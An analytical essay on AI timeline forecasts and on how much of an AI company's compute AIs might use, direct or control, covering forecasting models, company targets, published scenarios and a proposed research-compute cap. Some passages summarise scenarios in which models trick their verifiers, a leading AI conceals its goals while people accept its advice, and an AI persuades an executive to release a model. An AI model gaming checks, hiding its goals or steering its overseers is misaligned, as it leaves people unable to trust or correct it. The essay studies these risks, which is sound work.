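The next step is to automate research taste. In the model, the median researcher at an AI company has a taste score of 1. Lifland originally estimated 3.7 for a top researcher, meaning that each experiment this person picks is worth 3.7 times as much as one the median researcher picks. AIs' taste improves with effective compute, and the simulated company replaces each researcher's judgement with an AI's once the AI's is better. This makes the handover gradual, since an AI with median taste would already choose experiments better than half the staff. The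 handover ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which matches the best human researcher and makes the rest of the research staff unnecessary.

Better research taste and more experiments improve the software, which raises effective compute, which further improves the AIs' taste. This feedback speeds up research, but ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Whether each doubling of research speed takes less or more time than the one before depends on which effect is stronger.

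With the median settings of the older model behind *AI 2027*, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the last. With Lifland's median settings in the new model, each would take 20% longer than the last if taste were the only thing improving. So if the first doubling took ten months, four doublings would take about 25 months in the old model and 54 in the new one. But doublings still got faster in 38% of Lifland's simulations, and growth in compute speeds up all of them. Overall, Lifland gave superintelligence a 60% chance of arriving within three years of an AC.

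### What each milestone means for control of compute

An Automated Coder carries out experiments that people choose. Under the December definition, the company can run its AI coders on 5% of its compute. They write the code, launch the runs and fix what breaks, but if people still pick the questions and design the tests, AIs direct little compute beyond that 5%. The coders build experiments faster, but the company still has to ration chips among them, so people could keep making the larger choices for some time.

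Only an AI with research taste can take over those choices. A company that made full use of a Superhuman AI Researcher would let it pick the experiments and probably plan the training runs. If compute were divided as AI 2027 projects for the end of 2027, this would raise the share that AIs direct from 6% to between 41% and 83%.

Neither milestone by itself gives AIs any discretion, since a company could own an SAR and still require a person to approve every run. The same is true of Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A TED-AI could do well at the managers' job of dividing a budget between research and customers, but only if the managers or the board gave it that job.

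The December version also divides compute between training, experiments and automated coders in fixed proportions, so AIs in the model gain control only through a change in who makes the decisions. The team assumed these proportions and didn't test them against what a company would find most profitable. Brendan Halstead, who helped build the model, said they expected this question to affect the results less than others they had to work on.

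### Why the December dates were later

With Lifland's median settings, the older model put the superhuman coder, a somewhat stronger milestone than the AC, in January 2027, and the new model put it in December 2031. About two of the five years' difference came from a smaller speed-up from AIs that had automated only part of the work. The older model ignored diminishing returns, so doubling research effort permanently doubled the speed of progress, and a bug also exaggerated how much early AIs would help.

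Another year came from counting experiment compute, which the older model had left out. Slower projected growth in compute and staff added about a year, and revised estimates of other inputs, mainly for time horizons, added the last year. The shift came mostly from corrections to the team's modelling. AI progress had been slightly slower than they expected, but not nearly enough to explain a five-year shift.

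### Extrapolating coding uplift

The time-horizon method has a serious weakness, because nobody knows what horizon an AC needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) therefore introduced a method they prefer. It starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at an AI company. An uplift of 1x means no speedup, so they extrapolate uplift minus 1 and assume that this gain doubles at a steady rate.

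Kokotajlo's median estimates in August were an uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20x for an AC. The gain, which is the uplift minus 1, must therefore rise from 1 to 19. This takes log₂(19), or about 4.2 doublings, which is 21 months. Counting from mid-August 2026, the AC arrives in May 2028.

The table changes one input at a time and keeps the other two at Kokotajlo's medians.

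| Input changed | Doublings needed | Months | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 1.2x | 6.6 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Uplift today is 4x | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Gain doubles every 3.5 months | 4.2 | 15 | November 2027 |
| Gain doubles every 10 months | 4.2 | 42 | March 2030 |
| AC needs 10x | 3.2 | 16 | December 2027 |
| AC needs 32x | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |

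The forecast date depends most on the doubling time. If today's gain is half what Kokotajlo thinks, the date is later by one doubling, or five months, but it is 21 months later if the doubling time is twice as long as he thinks.

The evidence for the doubling time is thin. It comes mainly from surveys of Anthropic's staff, which put the uplift at 1.25x in September 2025 and 4x in April 2026. The gain above 1x rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to about 3.5 months because the later survey concerned Claude Mythos Preview, which was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought the trend was slower.

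If staff overstate the gain by the same factor every time, the doubling time stays the same. But the earlier figure is a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the later one is a geometric mean, so some of the rise may come from the change in method.

Estimates of today's uplift also vary a lot. A METR study found 1.04x to 1.2x, though METR thinks this is too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, privately estimated 1.7x for all AI research labour, and the uplift for coding is probably higher. Kokotajlo's 2x is a compromise between figures that would give dates for the AC almost two years apart.

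The full model adds feedback, in which the gain doubles faster as AIs approach complete automation of coding and AI-assisted research raises effective compute sooner. The team also ran the model with two other methods of placing the AC. One is the old time-horizon method, and the other extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue, which has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score.

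All three methods gave similar dates, which AI Futures Project found somewhat encouraging. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent forecasts would be, because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods. Lifland had also looked at the simple uplift model's results before setting his own uplift estimates.

### How the medians moved

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
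|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 | |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 | |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

The December medians are the ones the team used as a baseline in April. Kokotajlo had originally written 2030 and Lifland mid-2032.

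The April change was mostly a response to faster progress in coding. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that METR's revised test suite and several new models led Kokotajlo to shorten his estimate of the time-horizon doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland to shorten his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the horizon he thought an AC would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Use of coding agents was also growing quickly. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, passed $2.5 billion in annualised revenue nine months after its release.

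In August, Kokotajlo mostly accepted the improved model's results. He moved his date one month earlier because events had been moving at about three quarters of the pace described in AI 2027. Lifland and Halstead set their dates later than the model's to allow for errors in it.

In August, the three forecasters' 10th percentiles for an AC were all between January and June 2027, but their 90th percentiles were April 2030 for Kokotajlo, January 2050 for Halstead and October 2070 for Lifland. AI Futures Project attributes much of the disagreement between Kokotajlo and Lifland about coding to intuition. Recent coding agents make Kokotajlo feel that an AC is a year or two away, and Lifland doesn't share that feeling.

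In forecasting what happens after an AC, Kokotajlo and Lifland disagree most about how quickly research taste improves as effective compute grows. In August, Kokotajlo's median for this rate was 3 on the model's scale and Lifland's was 2.3. Lifland had just raised his from 2.1 after seeing early results from a test of AIs' research judgement. The rate affects how long people keep choosing experiments after AIs take over the coding.

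Since August, the team has based all these dates on the assumption that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. The team hadn't been clear about this before, as some members had assumed it and others hadn't thought much about it. If a government limits training runs, or a company holds back its AI researchers until it trusts them, the milestones could arrive years later without disproving the forecast.

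### The return to 2027

In November 2026, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, on an internal index that combines many benchmarks. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for this estimate, and a range of 1.1 to 2.9 when METR changed its assumptions about how hard the test questions were. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

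In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) convert this into a speed-up from AI of about 1.7x, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

The update's authors all now think an SAR will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately and substantially slows AI development. They give TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Three months earlier, Lifland's median for the easier AC milestone was January 2030.

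The team reached similar dates in several ways. If AIs' research taste keeps improving at its recent rate, an SAR arrives around July or September 2027. Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AIs have automated point to late 2027, and its staff's reports of their own productivity point to mid-2028. Among the AI Futures Model simulations that matched a 1.7x speed-up in November, the median was February 2027. The median was later when the team also required a 1.2x speed-up in May, which implies slower growth.

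Nearly all of these methods rely on data from one company, so METR's estimate could still be wrong even though they agree. METR presents the 80% as a guess, and its public report omits the evidence that growth in training compute can't explain the acceleration. thezvi adds in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore can't check two of the points that matter most for whether the acceleration will continue.

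Others moved towards shorter timelines after the report but did not go as far as the team. thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 a little below 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, rejects the forecasts because data on real work inside OpenAI and Google show much slower growth than benchmarks do. So a date from 2028 onwards is still a reasonable forecast, but the team that did most to develop the modelling behind such dates no longer holds it.

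### A simpler model from METR

METR researcher Thomas Kwa thought the AI Futures Model was too complicated and too sensitive to time horizons. It has 33 parameters, and changing one of them, which controls whether each doubling of the time horizon comes faster than the last, can move the AC from 2028 to 2049. In February 2026 he published a version with eight parameters, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. Three equations do the work:

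```
Research output:           R = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ
Growth of software:        dS/dt = R × S^(1 − β)
Share of tasks automated:  f = σ( v × (log(C × S) − log E) )
```

L is human labour, C is compute, S is software efficiency, and f is the share of research tasks that AIs can do. In the equation for research output, people work only on the tasks AIs can't do. If AIs do half the tasks, each remaining task gets twice as many people, and if they do 99%, each gets a hundred times as many. The exponent on labour, α, ranges from about 0.1 to 0.35. At 0.2, a hundred times the labour per task yields only about 2.5 times the research output. Compute has a larger exponent, ζ, so adding chips helps more than adding the same proportion of workers.

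In the equation for software growth, β represents ideas getting harder to find, so with a higher β, each further improvement requires more research than the last. The equation for automation uses σ, an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. E is the effective compute at which AIs can do half of all research tasks, and v sets how quickly automation rises with capability. Across METR's range for v, going from 50% to 73% automation takes 4.5 to 67 times as much effective compute.

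METR assumes that at the start of 2026 AIs could do 25% to 50% of research tasks, and that software efficiency was growing 5-fold a year and compute 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold a year. By a rough calculation with v and f at the middle of their ranges, 99% automation requires about two million times as much effective compute, which would take almost six years at that rate, until late 2031. METR's simulations have a median of late 2032, or mid-2032 in another part of the note, presumably because compute growth slows after 2029 and ideas get harder to find.

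Kwa made three assumptions that he considers conservative. The first is that progress doesn't speed up in the way that time horizons might. The second is that the share of research AIs automate approaches 100% but never reaches it. The third is that AIs can't compensate for slow human work on one task by doing more of another, so the tasks left to people always hold back research as a whole. The model also has no separate role for research taste, although superhuman taste could make progress much faster. The model is less conservative about compute, which can make up for missing labour more easily than in the AI Futures Model.

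The result is fairly robust to changes in the inputs. If β is as high as 0.9, the median moves only to 2034, and it reaches 2036 only if β is high and automation is slow. Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. His model gives limited independent support for this conclusion, since he built it from the AI Futures Model and both link effective compute to automation with the same kind of curve. He also spent only about 15 hours on it and puts little weight on the exact year.

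The November estimate is hard to fit into this model. Even with α at 0.35, automation can raise research output 1.7-fold only if AIs do at least 78% of research tasks. In the model, that share rises from at most 50% in January to 78% in November only if nearly every relevant input is at its most favourable value. AIs may have automated research faster than METR assumed in February, labour may matter more than METR's range for α allows, or the 1.7x estimate may be too high.

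The model also doesn't specify who controls the compute at 99% automation, because it doesn't separate choosing experiments from carrying them out. In the model, people always keep some of the work. If the last 1% is fixing awkward hardware faults, AIs could be directing nearly all research, but if it is deciding what to study and approving large runs, people could still control how the company uses its chips.

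### Dates from inside the companies

OpenAI has the most explicit public schedule. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, written in February 2026, describes OpenAI's plan to have hundreds of thousands of automated research "interns" within about nine months and a fully automated workforce within about two years. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached the intern stage by its own measurements, and gave March 2028 as its target for an automated AI researcher.

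People keep a lot of control over OpenAI's interns, directing their work and setting the research priorities. The interns do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An automated researcher would presumably choose more of its own experiments, but even a fully automated workforce could have human managers who set its goals and budget. March 2028 is a target rather than a forecast. OpenAI can put more chips and staff into meeting it, but it has reasons to announce an ambitious date whether or not it expects to succeed.

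Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt gives this about a 6% chance, though he has to define "powerful AI" more precisely before he can estimate it. The post predates METR's November report.

In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in *Automating AI Research* that there was about a 60% chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028, and a 30% chance by the end of 2027. He means that a frontier model could train its own successor autonomously. He expects a demonstration with a smaller model sooner, within a year or two, because frontier models are far more expensive and depend on the work of many people.

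He argues that most AI research is engineering. Researchers make a system larger, find out what breaks, fix it and repeat. AIs are already good at many of these steps. In one of Anthropic's tests, models must speed up the code that trains a small language model. Claude Opus 4 made the code 2.9 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times faster in April 2026. A person would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

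AIs were weaker at improving a model's abilities through further training. The best scored 25% to 28% in a test where versions made by human researchers scored 51%. Clark also sees little evidence that AIs can produce radically new ideas, so he doubts that full automation will come in 2027. If it hasn't come by the end of 2028, he will conclude that current methods have a fundamental flaw that people must fix.

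Clark's event goes further than an Automated Coder or OpenAI's interns because it leaves people no role in the research. Managers could still decide whether the AI may start a frontier training run. A demonstration with a small model would show that AIs can do the whole job, but it would use only a tiny fraction of the company's compute.

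## Scenarios in which people keep deciding how most compute is used

Clark thinks AIs will probably be able to do AI research without people by the end of 2028. Other published scenarios run to 2030 or later with people still deciding how AI companies use most of their chips. In some, AIs stay unreliable or weak at open-ended work, so a company gains little by putting them in charge. In others, governments restrict what companies may do with AIs that are already good enough.

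If people stay in charge only because AIs make too many mistakes, they stay in charge until the mistakes become rare. A legal limit on AI control could last longer, but only while governments are able and willing to enforce it.

None of the slower scenarios gives a share of compute that AIs use, direct or can reassign. *The future of AI*, the web edition of one set of scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations, gives numerical projections for only two quantities, training compute and the automation of AI research. Readers have to infer who controls compute from the scenarios' descriptions of who does the research and who sets its goals.

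### When AIs stay unreliable

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) describes five scenarios, each with two endings. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, published them as a tool for policymakers who have to act under uncertainty.

In the slowest scenario, the Plateau, AI companies run short of good training data and find synthetic data expensive and ineffective. By mid-2026, most AI chips are doing post-training, in which programs called verifiers check whether the models' attempts succeed. AI coding agents write many of the verifiers, so they influence a large use of compute. But each field needs its own verifier, and models learn to trick the verifier instead of mastering the task. Verifiers written by AIs are often easier to trick. A company in this position can't train an AI to have good research judgement, because it has no dependable way to score it.

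In the Plateau scenario, people make the largest compute decision. At the start of 2027, the managers of FrontierAI, the fictional leading company, bet on one last training run with five times as much compute as any public model has used. In one ending, the new agent is only slightly more reliable, and investors leave. In the other, the run succeeds, rivals copy the method, and criminals misuse a freely downloadable version. AIs don't take over a company's research in either ending.

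In Big AI, a somewhat faster scenario, agents can handle projects that last several weeks with very little help. People still set the objectives, because the agents sometimes misread instructions or make serious errors. In the scenario's early stage, the agents speed up R&D by 50% compared with 2024 systems, but they cannot do original scientific research. The dominant companies then concentrate more on selling and integrating their products than on raw capability.

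In one ending of Big AI, agents do an estimated 40% of all cognitive work in the American economy by 2029. Most of those agents work for customers, so the compute that runs them counts as external deployment. The 40% figure therefore does not measure control of a developer's chips, since a developer could run all of these agents while its own staff chose every experiment. In the other ending, people also control the compute, but they are the executives of three American companies, which force governments to weaken regulation by threatening to withdraw their services.

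The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), written to help UK departments test their policies, has two scenarios in which progress slows after 2028. In Slow Burn, compute, data and the limits of current model designs hold AI back. In Open Frontier, the main cause is conflict that disrupts the supply of chips. In both, AIs write nearly all code and complete technical tasks that would take an expert days, but they speed up AI research without fully automating it. Skilled people remain better at strategy, setting goals and judgements about values. Dividing a compute budget between projects requires all of these, so a company in either scenario would have a practical reason to leave that job to people.

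"Slow" is relative here. Even the lowest capability score in the set describes AIs that are substantially more capable than those of 2026.

Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?* (2025) describes AIs in a similar role without assuming a slowdown. It extends current trends in compute, investment and benchmark scores to 2030. It concludes that AIs should by then be able to write complex scientific software from a plain-language description and help mathematicians turn proof sketches into formal proofs. Researchers still choose the problems, and the AIs are very capable assistants. Epoch AI gives no figure for how much compute AIs would direct.

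Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a more general case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its economic effects to take decades. Better AI methods can arrive quickly, but companies have to turn them into useful products, and organisations have to change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people can limit an AI's power to change things in the world even while its capability grows. They expect people's jobs to consist more and more of specifying tasks for AIs and supervising them.

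Their economic argument is that a poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. They don't apply it to compute budgets or estimate what share of compute AIs will control, but it extends naturally to compute. An agent that mistakenly ran 100,000 H100s for a week would waste about $34 million at $2 per GPU-hour. A company could sensibly let agents launch small experiments and still want a person to approve a run of that size.

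### The same AIs with different authority

The UK scenarios are most useful for showing that capability alone does not determine how much authority AIs have. Slow Burn and Open Frontier have the same capability score, as do the two middle scenarios, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, but the AIs' authority differs greatly within each pair.

| UK scenario | AI research by 2030 | Authority of AIs across the economy |
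|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | AIs speed it up but don't fully automate it | Often limited; workers check on agents periodically |
| Open Frontier | AIs speed it up but don't fully automate it | Often significant access and autonomy |
| Augmented Growth | AIs do a large proportion, with diminishing returns | People remain "in the loop" for most tasks |
| Transformation Economy | AIs do a large proportion, with diminishing returns | People are "out of the loop" for most cognitive tasks |
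| Take-Off | Automated research improves AIs very rapidly | People sign off on decisions they struggle to understand |

The Government Office for Science uses "in the loop" to mean that people have meaningful oversight or decision-making authority over what an AI does. In both middle scenarios, AIs can do most of the work of a remote employee and complete tasks that would take an experienced person a month or longer. Law, custom and a shortage of compute keep people in the loop in Augmented Growth. In Transformation Economy, an AI worker is much cheaper than a person, and some slower firms accept the legal risks to catch up with rivals that have already automated.

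In Transformation Economy, people still approve the main strategic decisions but overrule AIs less and less. On the scale of delegation set out earlier, this looks like agents running whole projects while people decide which ones to fund. The amount of compute at AI discretion could be quite large, whereas in Augmented Growth it could be close to zero with the same AIs.

These descriptions cover the economy in general, so they are only a rough guide to what an AI company would do with its own chips. They do support the narrower conclusion that the prediction "AIs will automate a large proportion of AI research by 2030" could be true whether people make nearly all the decisions about compute or only a few.

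### The faster scenarios in the same sets

Both sets also include a scenario in which people lose control of AI research. Özcan and her co-authors' Take-off is similar to AI 2027 but slightly slower, and companies reallocate compute before authority shifts to AIs. In 2025, companies shift compute from consumer services to experiments and strictly limit customers' use. By mid-2026, researchers supervise teams of agents that test hypotheses, and algorithmic development goes twice as fast. Overall innovation is only 1.5 times as fast, because chips limit how many experiments can run at once.

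In Özcan and colleagues' scenario, companies in 2027 train agents on complete logs of past research to predict which ideas will work. R&D then runs three times as fast as before, and by September researchers spend most of their time reading the results of experiments that ran overnight. By the summer of 2028, two companies, one American and one Chinese, have almost fully automated their R&D. Tens of thousands of agents design the experiments and largely organise the training of their successors. AIs would then direct nearly all research compute. In AI 2027, AIs choose nearly all the experiments somewhat less than a year earlier. FrontierAI's chief executive asks the AI for strategic advice, and it persuades him to release a model he had wanted to keep internal. By 2030, AIs run whole organisations and people approve the AIs' recommendations.

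In another scenario from that set, the Arms Race, people remain in management and in charge of ideas through mid-2028, although AIs write most of the software. The US government and three companies work together in secret, state-owned data centres, so officials gain a say in decisions about compute that company managers used to make. Forecasts within the scenario put the arrival of superhuman AI before 2029.

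In the UK's Take-Off scenario, AIs outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029. A partnership between the US government and leading companies controls the best systems, but the leading AI has goals that it conceals well, and people almost always accept its recommendations. The Government Office for Science gives none of its five scenarios a probability and deliberately leaves out any UK policy response. The number of slower scenarios in either set therefore doesn't show that people will probably stay in charge.

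### Could AIs learn the missing skills?

The main objection to the technical ground is that AIs may be losing the weaknesses it depends on. In the slower scenarios, people still handle strategy and original ideas because AIs are bad at them. But Lifland and his co-authors expect AIs to match the best human researchers in 2027, partly because AIs' research taste has been improving quickly. If they are right, a company would no longer need people to pick its experiments and might get better experiments without them.

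One reply, drawing on Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, is that doing research well is different from having authority over its budget. A company can use an AI's proposals and still make its own decisions, just as it can take a consultant's advice without letting the consultant control its spending. An AI that is usually right can also make a rare mistake that does more harm than a year of waiting for human approvals. And if a shortage of chips limits research, faster decisions help a company less than they otherwise would.

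The argument that AI adoption will be slow is stronger for most of the economy than for AI companies, so slow adoption elsewhere is weak evidence that AI companies would adopt slowly. A hospital that adopts AI has to satisfy regulators, retrain its staff and worry about liability. A company that lets an agent choose its experiments needs no new customers and mostly risks wasting its own compute. It also has engineers who understand the agents and can measure how good their choices were.

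Requiring human approval also slows a company down more as AIs improve. The Government Office for Science warns that if AIs can't master work that is hard to check, decision-making is liable to become the slowest step in a highly automated lab. A company in that position could keep people in charge at first because the AIs' judgement is poor. Once the AIs' judgement improves, people would be the bottleneck, and there would no longer be a technical reason to keep them in charge.

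The slower scenarios mostly allow for this. In the outlook for Slow Burn, a new model design could end the slowdown and catch institutions unprepared. In the outlook for Augmented Growth, the reasons for keeping people in the loop may stop applying to more and more jobs after 2030. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept a limit to their view. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they and members of the AI 2027 team agree that a sufficiently general and capable AI would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it soon. They disagree largely about whether such an AI is coming soon. The technical ground therefore supports people staying in charge for some years, but it gives no particular reason to expect them to stay in charge of AIs that are better than they are at research.

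### AI 2040: Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026) describes a default path on which superintelligence arrives in 2030. It recommends an agreement to prevent this, but doesn't predict that one will be reached. The agreement would limit research compute and include a pause once AIs reach the level of top human experts.

The plan to pause at top-expert level can't rely on the AIs being too weak to allocate a compute budget, because AIs at that level are close to the TED-AI of the later forecasts. As in the slowdown ending of AI 2027, people would need rules and institutions to keep authority over AIs that could do most of the research without them.

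Kokotajlo gives an example of a limit on research compute in which a company reserves 80% of its compute for customers and leaves 20% for research. To meet this limit, Anthropic would have had to cut the share of its compute spending that went to R&D and internal use in the first half of 2026 by about 70%, and OpenAI would have had to cut its R&D share for 2025 by about 60%. Companies may choose to keep much of their compute for paying customers without such a limit, but neither of these two has recently come close to 80%.

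### What a 20% cap would limit

The cap would restrict the three measures of AI control to different degrees. The table applies the cap to AI 2027's projection for the last quarter of 2027, when the leading company has 15 million H100e and uses 83% of that compute for research. The table assumes that the company divides its remaining research compute between agents, experiments, data and training in the same proportions as before.

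| Measure | AI 2027's projection | With a 20% cap |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used by AI workers | 6% (900,000 H100e) | 1.4% (about 220,000 H100e) |
| Compute directed by AI workers | At most 83% (12.5 million H100e) | At most 20% (3 million H100e) |
| Research compute at AI discretion | Not given | Anywhere from 0% to 20% |

The figures in the right-hand column are calculations for this comparison and don't come from Plan A. The cap would cut the number of agents from 600,000 to about 145,000 if their speed and size stayed the same. But if the company ran fewer experiments and more agents, AI workers' share of compute could rise well above 1.4% without breaking the rule.

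The cap most clearly affects how much compute AIs direct. Even if AIs designed every experiment and launched every training run, they would direct at most 20% of the company's compute. This is less than half of the 41% they would direct at the end of AI 2027 if people kept control of training and data generation.

It doesn't affect who decides how that 20% is used. A company would comply whether it required a person to approve each run or gave an AI the entire research budget and let it decide what to study. In the second case, AIs would have full control of the company's research and 3 million H100e to carry it out, which is more than Epoch AI estimates any leading developer has today.

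Requiring the company to use the reserved 80% of its chips for customers doesn't guarantee that people decide how those chips are used either. Someone still has to decide which customers come first, which models they get and what they pay. If an AI makes these choices, it has discretion over much of the company's compute, even though it can't move any of those chips into research. A government that wants people to decide how most compute is used would also need to limit what the company delegates to AIs, perhaps by requiring a person to approve every large change in allocation.

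A cap on research's share of compute also allows more research compute as the total grows. Cutting the share from 83% to 20% divides research compute by about four. In AI 2027, the leading company's compute grows 60-fold in a little under three and a half years, which means it quadruples in around 14 months. A capped company would therefore reach a given amount of research compute about 14 months after an uncapped one. That delay would be useful while AIs are improving quickly, but to hold research compute steady, the cap would have to fall every year or be set as an absolute amount.

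### Limits on release and limits on research

In the Diplomacy scenario, the European Commission pledges in 2028 to reserve 35% of the computing capacity at its new AI Gigafactories for safety and security research, and a new public body allocates that share. Like Kokotajlo's example, this pledge sets compute aside for a purpose. People also control the budget, though Özcan and colleagues don't specify whether AIs may choose the experiments.

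Under the other rule, the United States and China agree in early 2029 to stop their companies from releasing more capable models, but neither is willing to ban internal development. A company that can't sell its best model may need fewer chips for external deployment and have more reason to use them for research. The agreement could thus raise the share of compute that AIs direct, while an 80/20 rule would lower it, although both could reasonably be called a pause.

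In one ending, the release agreement holds for about two and a half years. By mid-2031 FrontierAI has research agents as good as specialised scientists, and enough compute to run tens of thousands of them at roughly fifty times human speed. The US government then allows a limited number to work for twelve months on scientific projects it has approved, in isolated government data centres that send continuous records to a federal testing body. People choose the projects and presumably leave many smaller decisions to the agents.

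### Could anyone enforce a cap?

The most serious practical objection to a cap on research compute is that an inspector can count a company's chips much more easily than find out what each one is doing. In the Multipolar World ending of the Arms Race, auditors work at major data centres and chip factories, but companies develop ways to improve a model that use large amounts of inference, and from outside this looks like ordinary customer use. Under an 80/20 rule, a company could do the same and report it as service to customers. It could also sell capacity to a separate firm that does AI research and shares the results.

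The governments in that ending respond with sweeping restrictions on commercial AI, and markets crash. The governments also worry that someone could coerce the auditors, or that better algorithms could make small hidden data centres sufficient for dangerous training runs. A country that suspects its rivals of cheating also has a reason to cheat.

Even an inexact cap can be useful. If the company in AI 2027 disguised research as customer service on 5% of its compute, it would have to mislabel the work of 750,000 H100e, and its research share would rise from 20% to 25%, still far below 83%. Auditors could compare the company's reported service with its revenue and its customers' records, and interview staff. They would probably miss small violations, but the company would find it much harder to hide an increase in research from a fifth to four fifths of its chips.

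Better hardware might help with smaller violations. In the Multipolar World ending, countries hope to replace existing chips within two years with tamper-proof ones that record and restrict training. In another ending, officials doubt that such devices would work, because someone might remove them or secretly make chips without them. The hardware would also reveal more about what a chip is doing than about who decided to use it that way.

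## How much compute would go to automated research

In AI 2027, the leading company has no cap on research. At the end of 2027 it uses 83% of its compute for research, including 35% for experiments and 6% for running AI workers. Much of this split comes from Dean's guesses that the company would limit the number of AI workers so that they have enough chips to test their ideas, and that it would move compute from customers to research.

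Either guess could be wrong even if AIs improve as fast as the scenario describes. An error about the number of AI workers would mostly change how much compute they use, while an error about customers would change how much they could direct.

### Can more labour make up for fewer experiments?

Research labour means thinking up ideas, writing code and interpreting results, whether people or AIs do it. If extra labour can make up for a shortage of experiments, labour and experiment compute are substitutes. If extra labour is of little use without more experiments, they are complements. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements. A standard formula for research output R is:

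```
R = [ w × E^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − w) × L^((σ−1)/σ) ]^(σ/(σ−1))
```

E is experiment compute, L is labour, and w is the weight on experiments. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes R = E^w × L^(1−w). The table weights both inputs equally and shows what happens when a company adds labour but no experiment compute.

| Elasticity σ | Output with 10 times the labour | With 100 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
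|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 30 times | No limit |

At an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited labour only doubles output, and the first tenfold increase in labour provides about four fifths of that gain. At an elasticity of 2, a company could keep speeding up its research just by adding workers.

### Splitting a fixed research budget

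AI workers need chips too, so a company with a fixed amount of compute can add workers only by running fewer experiments. In the simplest case, σ is 1 and output is I^a × E^(1−a), where I is the compute that runs AI workers. Raising I by 1% while holding E fixed raises output by about a%.

Moving one chip from experiments to workers raises output by a fraction a/I and lowers it by (1−a)/E. The company does best when these are equal, because then it gains nothing by moving another chip either way:

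```
a / I = (1 − a) / E,  where I + E = B
so I = a × B and E = (1 − a) × B
```

B is the whole budget for workers and experiments. If a is 0.15 and the company has 1,000 chips, it should run AI workers on 150 of them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general version of this result. If a company spends efficiently, the share of its research spending that goes to an input equals the percentage by which output rises when it buys 1% more of that input. If the company doesn't spend efficiently, the share still reflects what its managers believe.

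AI 2027 allocates 6% of compute to workers and 35% to experiments, which implies that a is about 0.15. Dean's figures for 2026 are 4% and 6%, which imply that a is 0.40. This simple case can't produce both results, because with a fixed exponent the best share stays the same however good the AIs become.

Suppose AI workers get q times as much research work out of each chip. The best ratio of compute for workers (I) to compute for experiments (E) then changes by a factor of q^(σ−1), where σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two. If σ is below 1, the company should give the more productive workers a smaller share of the chips, because they now generate ideas faster than the company can test them. The next table shows the effect of making workers ten times as productive, starting from the 2026 split, in which they get 40% of the budget.

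| Elasticity σ | Workers' best share of the budget for workers and experiments | As a share of all compute, if that budget is 41% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 17% | 7% |
| 1 | 40% | 16% |
| 2 | 87% | 36% |

A fall from 40% to 15% requires the elasticity of substitution between labour and experiments (σ) to be about 0.4 if workers become ten times as productive per chip, or about 0.7 if they become a hundred times as productive. Dean doesn't state an elasticity, but the projection implicitly treats labour and experiments as complements.

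If AIs design all the experiments, they direct 41% of the company's compute in every row of the table. The elasticity therefore has hardly any effect on how much compute they direct, though it greatly affects how much AI workers use.

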